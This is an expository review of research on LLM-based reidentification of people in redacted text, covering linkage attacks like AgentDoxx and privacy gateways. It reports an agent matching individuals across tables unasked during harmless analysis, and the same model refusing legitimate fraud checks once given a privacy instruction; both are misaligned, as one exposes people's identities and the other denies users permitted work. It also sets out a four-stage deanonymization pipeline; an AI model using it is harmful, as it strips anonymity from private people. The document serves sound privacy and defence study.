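Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on private text (court cases, company emails and reviews of health providers) and then used them to fill in masked names. Ochs and Habernal report that the models recovered up to 18% of names in the court cases and 15% in the emails, but under 1% after training with differential privacy. Models trained on redacted text recovered none. The recovered names came from the models' memory of the training text, not from the masked sentences, so the results measure how much a trained model leaks, which was the study's question. They are a good reason not to release a redacted dataset alongside a model trained on the unredacted one.

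In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested whether language models could name the people in anonymised Swiss court rulings. They worked with Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which alone could check the guesses. Two small models trained on legal text correctly named one person from 7,673 rulings published in 2019, and no other model named anyone correctly. On the 50 rulings where other models had made the most plausible guesses, GPT-4 replied that the text did not contain the person's name. On Wikipedia biographies with the names masked, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right 71% of the time. This gap between famous people and ordinary litigants strongly supports Ochs and Habernal.

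The success came in a test on seven rulings in which the researchers had already identified the person by carefully matching details with newspaper articles. They put about 100 related articles per ruling into a searchable collection, along with 1,000 unrelated ones. Given the best-matching passages, GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, though it gave the full name in only one case. Without the articles, no model identified anyone.

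Ochs and Habernal reply that the press had already published these names, so redaction could not have protected them. That seems to overlook the other private details in a ruling. A newspaper may report that a named man got ten years in prison, while the ruling also describes his debts or his psychiatric history, and matching the two attaches those facts to his name. The study shows that the matching can work, but not how often it would, because the researchers chose only rulings they knew to be solvable and gathered the articles themselves. A web-search agent could now do much of that gathering, though.

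Charpentier and Lison concede that their models may have seen the biographies and judgments in training. Ochs and Habernal also note that one recovered name belonged to a government official who appears in many of the court's cases, and so was hardly private. But if the small model had memorised the judgments, it should have filled many gaps without any documents, and it filled fewer than 1% (first column of the table). The gains in the other columns therefore came mostly from the documents. The 11% to 15% for general documents is a fair estimate for this court, though perhaps a little high because of the model-written articles.

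Staab and colleagues checked for memorisation in their Reddit experiment by giving the models the first part of 720 longer comments and comparing their continuations with the real ones. The only close matches were things like well-known jokes, web addresses and a paragraph of law. They could not run the check on Anthropic's models, and it would not catch a vaguer memory of a user, but the result makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for GPT-4's score. Memorisation matters even less in *A False Sense of Privacy*, where the attacker works from text found by searching the redacted records.

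### Two tests on unfamiliar text

Ochs and Habernal also ran their own reconstruction attack, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on texts that the model had probably never seen. One set was 28 notices that Czech courts had posted online in October 2018. The courts remove the links within 30 days, but the files had stayed on the server, where the researchers found them by chance. The other set was 41 transcripts of travel video blogs, each with fewer than 100 views, that their creators had uploaded after the model's release. The researchers masked both sets with Presidio's patterns and a stronger spaCy model, then gave the attacker three guesses per gap and no documents to consult.

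The model guessed the exact text of 5.5% of the gaps in the court notices and 19% of those in the video transcripts. Across the 41 transcripts, its results ranged from no gaps recovered in 10 of them to just over half in one. It recovered two of the 243 personal names in the court notices (0.8%). The rate for names in the transcripts was 15.5%, but these were mostly public or religious figures such as the Buddha, and the model never recovered the name of a video's creator.

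Many of the successful guesses relied on details the redactor had missed. One court notice contained the same sentence, with a person's name in it, three times. The redactor missed the name once, and the model copied it into the other two gaps. In a video transcript, the unmasked phrase "I Love NY gift shop" revealed New York, which made other places easier to guess. These results therefore overstate what an attacker could do against a redactor that missed nothing.

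Exact-match scoring can understate what the model recovers. For one gap the right answer was "New York", and the model's guesses of "New York City", "NYC" and "Manhattan" all counted as misses. Exact matching can also count lucky guesses as recoveries. When the text gave no clue, the model guessed the most common Czech names, so people with very common names would be the most likely to have them "recovered", although those names would identify them least. Ochs and Habernal add that they translated the notices by machine and used a single prompt, and that the model might recover more with a better one.

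They regard even the video results as contaminated, because the model could recognise a description of Times Square from text in its training data. This objection goes too far. A model that has memorised a particular patient's notes has an advantage that most attackers would lack, but any attacker can be expected to know what Times Square looks like or which towns cast bells. A model that uses such knowledge to place Nora in Dunmarrow has inferred her town from the words the redactor left in.

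## Linking redacted text to a named person

An attacker who has worked out that Nora lives in Dunmarrow still doesn't know her real name. The next step is to link the text to a named person. In 2006, two American companies each published data with the names removed, and the results showed how little this linking takes.

In August 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from more than 650,000 subscribers for researchers to use. It had replaced each user name with a number, which kept each person's searches together. Jesdanun (2006), in *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up*, reports that the queries contained Social Security numbers and medical conditions, and that The New York Times traced one numbered user to a named woman. AOL deleted the file within days, but other people had already copied it. The company's chief technology officer left, and two other employees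 lost their jobs.

In October 2006, Netflix, then an online DVD rental service, released 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a $1 million contest to improve its recommendations. Each rating came with a date and a subscriber number. Netflix assured customers that even someone who knew all their own ratings and dates probably couldn't find their own record reliably. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a stranger could find a subscriber's record while knowing far fewer of that person's ratings and dates.

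Their method scores every record by how well it fits the few ratings the attacker knows about. Each matching film has a weight of 1/log *n*, where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The method accepts the top record only if its score exceeds the runner-up's by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores, and otherwise reports no match. This rule was necessary because Netflix had published records for only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the target might not be in the data.

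Narayanan and Shmatikov found that an attacker could single out 99% of Netflix records by knowing eight films a user had rated, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of records, two films were enough if the dates were right to within three days. They also used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences. Any film can serve as an indirect identifier for someone who knows that the target watched it.

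### From film ratings to free text

Narayanan and Shmatikov had structured data, but they had to design a scoring method for it. The AOL searches were free text, so a person had to read them. Language models now do much of both jobs, particularly when they run as agents, using tools such as web search or a code interpreter over many steps.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the 2006 data. For the Netflix test, they drew 1,000 subscribers at random, added errors to a few of each person's ratings and dates, and told the agent in plain English to find the matching record. Given two ratings, GPT-5 found 79% of the targets, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method and 53% for Claude 4.5. Given four or more, every method found over 90%. Finding one record among 1,000 is much easier than finding it among 480,000, so the results are weak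 evidence of how well the agents would do on the full dataset. They do show that an attacker can now give an agent plain instructions instead of designing a matching method.

For the AOL data, the researchers used a model to screen out users who had searched for their own names, then chose 40 search histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests. A Gemini agent with web access proposed an identity that the researchers could corroborate from public records in 10 of the 40 cases. Because they picked the 40 for their repeated clues, this result does not show how many of AOL's other subscribers an agent could name.

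Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, turned linkage of free text into a procedure with four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model reads what a person has written and reduces it to a profile of identifying facts. For Nora's line, the profile might be "woman, bell-founder, burned left hand, foundry fire".
2. **Search.** Software converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then shortlists the candidates whose numbers are closest.
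3. **Compare.** A reasoning model reads the shortlist, which has between 15 and 100 candidates, and picks the best match or none. In some versions a stronger model then examines that one pair more closely.
4. **Calibrate.** Each match gets a confidence score, and the attacker discards the matches below a chosen cut-off.

Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic that model providers could recognise and block such an attack, because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which people ask language models to do every day.

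### Why precision comes first

In these experiments, recall is the share of people whom the attacker names correctly, not the share of details that a detector finds. Precision is the share of the attacker's proposed matches that are correct. Lermen and colleagues report recall at a fixed precision, usually 90% or 99%.

Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure of these attacks. Suppose an attacker names someone for each of 1,000 redacted profiles and is right 400 times. Accuracy is 40%, but any particular name is more likely wrong than right, so each has to be checked. If the attacker names people for only 200 of the profiles and gets 190 right, accuracy falls to 19%. But a stalker or an employer could act on almost any of those names, and ten profiles are linked to the wrong person instead of 600.

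To check an attack's guesses, researchers need people who have revealed their identities somewhere, and such people are probably easier to find than those who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues concede that their measured recall may therefore be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people.

Even if it does, precision also depends on how many of the targets can be found at all. Let *π* be the share of targets who are somewhere in the attacker's collection of candidates. Let *T* be the share of these whom the attack names correctly, *M* the share of them whom it matches to the wrong person, and *F* the share of everyone else for whom it names somebody anyway. Then

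precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

An attack with *T* = 50%, *M* = 2% and *F* = 2% has a precision of 96% if every target is in the collection, 71% if one in ten is, and 20% if one in a hundred is. In the last case, four out of five matches are false, even though *T*, *M* and *F* are unchanged.

### Hacker News, LinkedIn and Reddit

In their most realistic experiment with known answers, Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles, web addresses and other identifying details. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost between one and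 four dollars.

These users had never hidden their identities, and Lermen and colleagues say the edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. A similar test identified only nine of 36 people who had posted on Reddit about careers in software, also at 90% precision. Many of their comments were general remarks about the industry that thousands of engineers could have written.

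The four-stage procedure doesn't need the open web, so the researchers could test it on fixed collections. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, it had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, it found 45.1% of the accounts. Embedding search alone found 4.4%, and an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from a model reading the shortlist. A model that saw these sites in training may have an unfair advantage, but memorisation alone doesn't easily explain why extra reasoning raised the result from 36.0% to 45.1%.

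People who leave fewer traces are much harder to identify. In another test, the procedure had to match Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in specialist ones, using only their opinions of films. It found 2.8% of 9,781 users at 99% precision. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

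Lermen and colleagues also extrapolate to larger collections. At 90% precision, recall for LinkedIn and Hacker News fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. A straight line through such points on a logarithmic scale gives about 45% for a million candidates, which is a reasonable guess because that collection is only about ten times larger than the one they tested.

They also make a bolder claim, that on Reddit accounts split into an earlier and a later half, the attack achieves at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 has a match. By the formula above, this requires the attack to falsely name someone for no more than about one in a million unmatched people. The test contained 5,000 unmatched people, and a single false match among them would have reduced the precision to about 4%. The claim therefore rests on finding no false matches in a sample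 far too small to measure so low a rate.

### Five attacks on the same interviews

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) introduced a tool that interviews people by chat and, after redacting some details, published 1,250 of its interviews with professionals about how they use AI. The interviewees were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. The interviews soon became the standard test of linkage on real text, and published success rates range from 3% to 27%.

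In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) started with the interviews with scientists, because the interviewer had asked each of them to describe a recent project from first idea to final output. A model picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for publications matching each description and rated its confidence in each candidate. It rated itself very confident about seven transcripts. Li read the papers and accepted six of the matches; the seventh project was probably still under review. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than fifty cents.

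A matching paper usually narrows the interviewee down to its authors, but some of the works were theses, which have a single author. A match can also harm interviewees by tying their names to what they said. Some doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow.

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down and asking for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been told not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard", and clarified the dataset's description. But the script for the general workforce had promised that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which a participant could easily have taken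 for a promise of anonymity.

Later attacks used the same interviews but counted differently.

| Study (2026) | Interviews attacked | Identified | Share of those attacked | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, January | 24 of the 125 scientists | 6 | 25% | The publication, checked by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues, February | 33 of the 125 scientists | 9 | 27% | The person, checked by hand |
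| Ko and colleagues, March | Scientists only | 6 | Not given | The person, backed by several public clues |
| Li, Wen and Li, May | All 1,250 | 53 | 4.2% | One person or a small group, such as a paper's authors |
| Wen and Li, October | All 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% | The same person in at least three of four runs |

Li's 25% success rate covers only the 24 scientists who discussed a published project, whereas Lermen and colleagues included all 33 who talked about their past research. Their agent named 11 people, and they rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile, leaving nine. As shares of all 125 scientists, the results are 4.8% for Li and 7.2% for Lermen and colleagues. Ko and colleagues also found six people, but they can't tell whether these are the same six Li found because nobody publishes the names.

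The remaining studies included a thousand people in ordinary jobs, who are less likely to have described their work in a publication. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) kept 53 transcripts as test material for defences, and accepted cases where the evidence pointed to a few people. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) was stricter. Its first pass gave 124 confident answers, but in 60 of these the agent had only found the Anthropic dataset online and named that as the source. Wen and Li repeated the search for each named person up to four times and kept those who came up in at least three runs, at least twice with high confidence.

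This left 43 people, and scientists were again easier to find than the rest. Repetition filters out lucky guesses but not a plausible mistake that the model makes every time, so some of the 43 identifications may be wrong. A better agent could surely find more people. The falling percentages in the table therefore don't mean that attacks have become weaker. Neither 25% nor 3.4% is the chance that an attacker will name a randomly chosen interviewee from another dataset.

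### Identification during harmless tasks

In all these experiments, someone set out to identify people. Ko and colleagues also tested whether an agent might identify people while working on something else. They built 60 pairs of tables. Each table had ten invented people and nine columns. One table in each pair was anonymised, and exactly one person appeared in both. A typical pair held a shop's purchase records and its anonymous product reviews.

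Each pair of tables came with three requests. One was harmless, such as asking whether customers who write reviews spend more over time. Another asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables, and the third asked it to find one particular customer's anonymous record. The results table shows how often each model identified the shared person, before and after the researchers added an instruction to protect privacy.

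| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 40% → 5% | 13% → 0% | 77% → 7% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% → 7% | 85% → 0% | 92% → 7% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% → 20% | 85% → 2% | 98% → 3% |

Claude 4.5 matched the person in about three-quarters of the cases where nobody had asked it to. The study design encouraged this, since Ko and colleagues kept only tasks that needed both tables, and comparing the ten rows in one with the ten in the other is an obvious way to start. But GPT-5 made such matches far less often and was still nearly as useful, scoring 0.87 for completing the analysis against Claude's 0.97, so most of Claude's matches were probably unnecessary.

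The privacy instruction worked, but it reduced Claude 4.5's usefulness much more than GPT-5's. On requests about a particular customer, Claude 4.5's usefulness fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because it began to refuse legitimate work such as checking for fraud. GPT-5's fell only from 0.87 to 0.82.

Ko and colleagues gave a web-searching agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, with names, email addresses and file paths masked, and it correctly named one member. No single conversation was enough to identify that person. The agent combined a rough location, an affiliation, a research topic and the timing of some events with public career histories. The researchers could check the answer because the group had no more than 12 possible users, but the agent had to find the name on the open web.

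### AgentDoxx: transcripts with known answers

No one outside Anthropic knows for certain who gave the real interviews, so nobody can accurately count the wrong or missed identifications. AgentDoxx, a test suite Wen and Li published in October 2026, avoids this problem by using 822 synthetic transcripts about real people whose identities are known.

Wen and Li selected people who had introduced themselves and answered questions on Reddit's r/IAmA forum and had linked to a working web page about themselves. A model extracted facts from the pages. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an interview for each person, with eight questions modelled on Anthropic's, and described employers and published works without naming them. Two other models flagged transcripts that revealed too much, and human reviewers redacted them. When 30 people tried to tell these transcripts from real ones, they were right 49.3% of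 the time, no better than chance.

The researchers tested 15 attack configurations, each a language model with particular settings for reasoning effort and web access. Those with web access could make up to ten searches per transcript, and the researchers blocked results from r/IAmA itself. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the transcripts. Two of these used the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching for misuse.

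Without web search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and a third open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still identified between 15% and 28% of the subjects from what they had learned in training. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash also relied on this knowledge in about half of their successes with search. They typically put the right name into their first query and used the web only to confirm it. Taking down the pages that mention a person would do little to prevent this kind of identification.

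In the remaining successes, the models found the name through web search. When the name appeared anywhere in the search results, the models gave the right answer 91% of the time, but even the best searcher's results included the name for only 53% of the transcripts. An attacker with better search tools could therefore do noticeably better with the same models.

### Keeping only the confident answers

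The agents often listed several candidates for one transcript, and Wen and Li count a transcript as identified if any candidate is right. For the six strongest configurations with search, only 18% to 45% of all candidates were correct. The agents also rated their confidence in each candidate. When Wen and Li kept only those rated "high" or "very high", 89% to 97% were correct. Kimi K3's confident answers still covered 39% of the transcripts.

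This filter takes the attacker almost no effort, since the model supplies the labels itself. It turns an unreliable list into one that can be used without checking every name, so an average accuracy below 50% is not very reassuring. The labels don't mean the same thing in every model, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it marked a name "very high", but only 44% of the time when it marked one "high". The precision of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" answers fell from 99% to 55% without search. An attacker would need to test a model on some people whose identities are known to learn which labels to trust.

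### Who the subjects were

Every person in AgentDoxx had a public web page and had announced themselves on Reddit. Journalists, filmmakers and company founders or chief executives made up 350 of the 822 people. Wen and Li warn against treating their figures as the risk for the general population.

The construction of the transcripts helps the attacker in another way. The biographical details in each one came from public pages, so nearly every clue had a match online. The model that wrote the transcripts had instructions to include as many of the person's details as would sound natural, and it included a little over half. Real interviewees also mention things that no web page records. A nurse with no online presence who talks about her shifts would be much harder to find.

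Occupation made a large difference even within this group. Averaged over the configurations, confident answers correctly named 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors. Universities publish a professor's post, field and papers, which together describe one person. Actors share their credits with the rest of the cast, and their transcripts contained fewer of their known details. Nora's rare trade would probably put her closer to the professor than to the nurse.

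### What the defences achieved

Li, Wen and Li ran Presidio over their 53 identifiable interviews from the Anthropic dataset. Agents still identified the interviewee in 26, 27 or 40 of them, depending on the attacking model. Part of the drop from 53 may be due to chance rather than redaction, because the same agent can identify a person in one run and miss them in the next.

Wen and Li compared more treatments on 143 of their synthetic transcripts, using 12 of the configurations as attackers. They chose only transcripts that at least one of the 12 had already identified, so the average accuracy before any treatment is 75.1%, compared with 48% for the best model on the full set. The table gives the average for all 12 attackers and the result for Kimi K3, one of the strongest.

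| Treatment | Characters changed | Average accuracy | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Presidio masks names and other entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Presidio, then a model paraphrases the text | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| A model paraphrases identifying passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 71.3% |
| Software removes identifying passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| A model inserts false attributes | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
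| Attacker's model gets a privacy instruction | 0% | 21.6% | 7.0% |

After Presidio had masked the text, at least one attacker could still identify 85.3% of the subjects. Presidio had little to mask because the clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a span of years.

The false attributes worked better. A model replaced each true fact about the person with a plausible false one of the same type, such as another city or field of research. This defeated every attacker on 44 of the 143 transcripts. On others, some reasoning models detected that the details contradicted each other, attributed this to transcription errors, and kept the candidate who fit the remaining facts. The model that replaced the facts also worked from the list used to write the transcript, which a publisher might not have. The altered transcripts contain false statements,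 which could make them unusable for research.

Removing identifying passages did almost as well without inventing anything. Wen and Li gave a model the records of earlier attacks, including the search queries and results, and had it mark the words that had led to the person. They then trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to do the same in new transcripts. The small model selected under 3% of the characters. It has not yet been tested against attackers, or on groups of people, unlike those in its training data.

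The privacy instruction, which tells the attacker's own model not to identify anyone, has the lowest average in the table, but it protects the text only from people who leave it in place. A company could add it to a public chatbot, but somebody using a downloaded model would omit it. The average also hides large differences. Two configurations fell to 0%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash still named the right person in 50.3% of the transcripts and Llama 4 Maverick did so slightly more often than without the instruction.

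An agent may also find the right name and withhold it. Of the 989 responses that named nobody, 37% came from agents that had retrieved the right name during their searches, and 58% still described the person, often with an employer and a field of research. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra (at its highest reasoning setting) both scored 0%, but Gemini had retrieved the name for 62% of the transcripts and Terra for 18%. A company that saves its agents' search logs would have those names on file, even though no user saw them.

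## Placeholders that are swapped back after a cloud model answers

A publisher can remove a name for good, but a gateway has to put it back. Suppose Nora wants a cloud model's help with a letter:

> Nora Tillbrook (555-0142) says her supervisor, Piers Wennick, ignored two warnings before the foundry fire in Dunmarrow. Draft her complaint to the insurer.

Jathanna (2026), in *SurrogateShield*, describes a gateway that runs on the user's own computer and replaces details with surrogates. It would handle Nora's message in six steps:

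1. Regexes search for formatted details such as the phone number, a spaCy model searches for names and places, and a small language model on the same computer checks the uncertain cases.
2. A generator invents a false value of the same kind for each detail. Nora becomes Alice Penhurst, her supervisor becomes Tom Harbin, and Dunmarrow becomes Pellbridge.
3. The gateway saves the pairs of real and false values in an encrypted file, with a separate file for each conversation.
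4. It sends the altered message to the cloud model, along with earlier turns of the conversation. It takes those turns from a second copy that holds only false values, because otherwise every follow-up question would send the real names again.
5. The model returns a complaint from Alice Penhurst about Tom Harbin.
6. The gateway searches the answer for each false value and puts the real one back. If it can't find a full name, it looks for parts of it, and then for near matches.

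Searching for parts of names can damage the answer. Jathanna gives the example of a user whose surrogate is Ashley Wise. If the gateway replaced every "Ashley", it would corrupt "Ashley County", so it searches for parts only when the full name is missing. But it would still corrupt "Alice Springs" in an answer that called Nora just "Alice".

The encryption protects the file if someone steals the computer or browses its folders, but not from malware that can read the computer's memory.

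### What the provider can still read

A gateway hides certain values but sends the rest of the text unchanged, because the model needs it to answer. Whatever form the replacements take, the provider still learns, for example, that a woman accuses her supervisor of ignoring warnings before a foundry fire. The forms differ in what else they reveal.

| Form | Nora's name becomes | What the provider also learns |
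|---|---|---|
| Typed placeholder | [PERSON_1] | What kind of detail is missing, how many people the message mentions, and which mentions match |
| Untyped placeholder | [P1] | Which mentions match; the kind of detail only from context |
| Surrogate | Alice Penhurst | The same as with a typed placeholder, but possibly not that anything is missing |
| Generalised description | a foundry worker | A vague but true version of the fact |
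| Format-preserving encryption | another name | The same as with a surrogate, and possibly which messages mention the same person |

Labels also let the provider link facts from different messages, for example that [PERSON_1] is a bell-founder and is allergic to penicillin. A gateway that starts a new list of labels for each conversation limits this linking to a single conversation.

Format-preserving encryption uses a secret key to turn a value into another of the same format, so a 16-digit card number becomes a different 16-digit number. In *Prϵϵmpt*, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025) built a gateway that encrypts values this way and decrypts those it finds in the answer, so it needs only the key and has no list of real names to store, lose or delete. However, the encryption is deterministic and each user has one key, so Nora's name would become the same false name in every message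 she sent. A provider that kept its logs could collect everything she had said under that false name. Such schemes accept an extra input, called a tweak, that could vary the false name, but the paper omits it from its description.

When restoring the original values, the gateway decrypts every name or number it recognises in the answer, including those the model supplied itself. If the model gave the insurer's real phone number, decryption would turn it into a wrong one. Users can prevent this by giving the gateway the original prompt again, so that it restores only values that appeared in that prompt.

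Encryption doesn't work for numbers the model has to reason about, such as an age or a salary. For these, Preempt adds random noise under metric differential privacy, a version of differential privacy that makes close values harder to tell apart than distant ones. It replaces a true value *x* with a value *i* with probability proportional to e^(−ε|*x*−*i*|/2), where a smaller ε means more noise. With ε = 1, an age of 50 stays 50 about 24% of the time and lands within two years about 72% of the time. Seeing the noisy age changes the odds between two ages one year apart by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. For ages ten years apart the limit is about 22,000, which is no protection in practice. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues deliberately allow this because they consider a person's rough age less sensitive than the exact one. The noise stays in the final answer because the gateway keeps no record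 of the true number.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also state a guarantee for whole prompts. An attacker submits two prompts that differ only in their hidden values, receives one of them in altered form, and must identify which one it was. The attacker's advantage runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. The theorem limits it to e^(*l*ε) plus a negligible term, where *l* is the largest difference between the hidden numbers. But e^(*l*ε) is never below 1, so the limit as stated does not restrict the attacker's advantage. The guarantee for a single number still holds. Neither guarantee covers "foundry fire", because the paper leaves the privacy risks of context to future work.

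Keeping the format does help the model. In one test, GPT-4 correctly answered all 31 questions about short documents when the gateway used format-preserving encryption. It got 71% right when random strings replaced the values, and 77% when the replacements had the wrong length.

### Whole documents, there and back

Most tests of gateways use short messages. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) uses 2,000 generated documents, such as contracts, medical summaries and letters, half in Russian and half in UK English. About 40% contain added noise, such as typos or digits written as words. The table shows the share of documents in which each tool left at least one whole value visible.

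| Tool | Russian | UK English |
|---|---|---|
| pii-roundtrip (Beskorovainyi's own) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| pii-guard | 60.8% | Russian only |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| Presidio | 87.1% | 61.1% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 97.0% | 81.1% |
| Prompt Anonymizer | English only | 100% |

The existing tools fail so often partly because each document gives them many chances to miss something. A document holds about 30 sensitive values in Russian and 26 in English, so GLiNER Guard Omni leaked values in most UK documents although it found 95.4% of the identity and account numbers and 88.9% of the names, addresses and organisations. The test also counts details that some tools were not designed to find. For example, pii-guard does not support organisations, and leaving them out lowers its figure from 60.8% to 31.5%.

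The winning tool combines pii-guard and GLiNER Guard Omni with extra rules, such as one that hides every other mention of a name or number once the tool has found it. Its results probably overstate its accuracy, because Beskorovainyi refined it on six earlier sets from the same document generator, and the tool and the generator share the code that checks identity numbers. Publishing the final documents and scoring rules before the run ruled out tuning to those documents, but not to the generator's style. Nobody has tested the tool on real documents.

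In a test of restoration, two open models with 9 and 12 billion parameters each wrote a summary and a reply letter for 190 documents per language. In English, the gateway failed to restore only one placeholder across all 760 answers, even though the models had altered 65 placeholders, for example by dropping a bracket. In Russian, it restored only about 94.6% of the name placeholders correctly, and about a quarter of the answers contained at least one wrong name. Russian names change their endings with their role in the sentence, and most of the failures were wrong forms, such as the plural "Kharitony" for the surname Kharitonov.

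An earlier version had appeared to restore every Russian placeholder. The scoring program compared each restored name with the one the gateway had stored, and 151 of the 1,097 stored names were wrong. When Beskorovainyi scored that run again against the original documents, the restoration rate for names was 94% to 95%. A perfect restoration score may therefore show only that the restored names match the stored ones, even where the stored ones are wrong.

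Models also lose placeholders or make up new ones. One of the two models, given pii-guard's own tags and instructions, left the tags out of 25 of 40 answers. With Beskorovainyi's tool, the same model invented 106 placeholders. Many were [ORG_2], in replies to certificates that named only one organisation. No gateway can restore invented placeholders, so the user sees a stray label.

The most worrying error came from an early version that gave people with the same surname the same placeholder. A landlord and tenant who shared a surname became one party in their contract, so restoration could put the wrong person's name on an obligation. Beskorovainyi considers this worse than a leak because the user is unlikely to notice, and the restoration score would not detect it either.

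### Attacking the altered message

*PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that tries to hide clues as well as names. It splits a message into short pieces and masks each in turn to measure how much harder it becomes for a small local model to infer something sensitive. If hiding "bell-founder" made Nora's town much harder to guess, the phrase would get a high privacy score. The gateway also estimates how much each piece helps to reconstruct others, on the assumption that the cloud model needs these links to do its task. It then hides pieces one at a time, as long as the privacy gained outweighs the links lost. Its placeholders, such as [P1], don't show what kind of detail they replace.

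With Llama 3.1 8B as the cloud model, an attacker recovered the exact hidden value in 4.5% of cases and worked out its type or meaning in 34.7%. With plain regex masking, the rates were 8.7% and 70.0%. Most of the improvement came from the clue scores, because without them the rates rose to 23.3% and 55.5%. When Gu and colleagues ignored the links between pieces, the rates fell to 2.1% and 23.8%, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions also fell, from 24.8% to 11.7%.

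Even 24.8% is about what a model would score by guessing among four options. Gu and colleagues give no score for unprotected questions, so the size of the loss is unclear. Their gateway does better than its rivals on most of the utility tests, but on this one Llama scored no better than chance with any of them.

Jathanna reports a test in which Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, tried to recover 196 original details from 100 altered messages. The prompt listed the kinds of details that a gateway had replaced. Haiku recovered none of the 196 when the gateway used surrogates, and three (one person's name and two places) when Presidio had inserted typed placeholders. Jathanna concludes that visible placeholders help an attacker by showing where to look.

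A result of zero does not mean that the risk is zero. Suppose the attacker recovers each value with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The probability of failing *n* times in a row is (1−*p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the largest *p* at which a run of failures that long would still have a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1−*p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 196 the bound is 1.5%, about the same as the share the attacker recovered from placeholders (3 of 196). The attempts were probably not independent, because each message held about two values and one revealing message could expose both. Counting the 100 messages instead of the 196 values raises the bound to 3.0%.

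The difference between zero and three recoveries is also weak evidence that surrogates are safer. If both methods protected the details equally well, each recovery would be just as likely with either method, and all three would occur with the same one a quarter of the time. Six recoveries against none would have met the usual 5% significance threshold.

Jathanna argues that a stronger attacker would do no better, because a surrogate is random and unrelated to the real value. The larger Claude Sonnet also recovered nothing in a pilot with 20 messages. A surrogate does reveal nothing by itself, but neither does a placeholder, and the attacker still recovered two places from the surrounding words, which are the same in both versions. A more capable model that knew the town was false could ignore it and work from the rest of the message, and Jathanna accepts that context can sometimes give a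 value away. The test messages also described invented people, so the attacker had nothing to find on the web. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the linkage that works so well on real interviews.

The gateway also reveals some places by design. If a user asks which pharmacies are open near an address, it keeps the street and shifts the house number by two to eight, so that the answer is still useful. It drops this exception when the message mentions certain sensitive topics, such as abortion or domestic violence.

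### Secrets with no fixed form

Some information that companies want to hide, such as an unannounced project, has no set format. Grötzner and Tippe (2026), in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, have a language model rewrite each prompt according to written rules based on the GDPR and German trade-secret law. The model drops sensitive details that the request doesn't need, replaces others with fictional ones, and makes the rest vaguer. It deletes other details only as a last resort. The rewritten prompt is meant to fit at least five real people or organisations, although the model only estimates that number.

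On 127 test prompts, the gateway neutralised 89.9% of the trade secrets that emerged only from context, compared with 3.1% for Presidio. The paper's headline comparison of 90% with under 5% comes from these figures. For secrets that stood alone, such as an internal code name, the figures were 97.6% and 28.8%. Presidio wasn't designed to find trade secrets, so its low scores are unsurprising, and the comparison mostly shows that a company can't rely on such a tool to find them.

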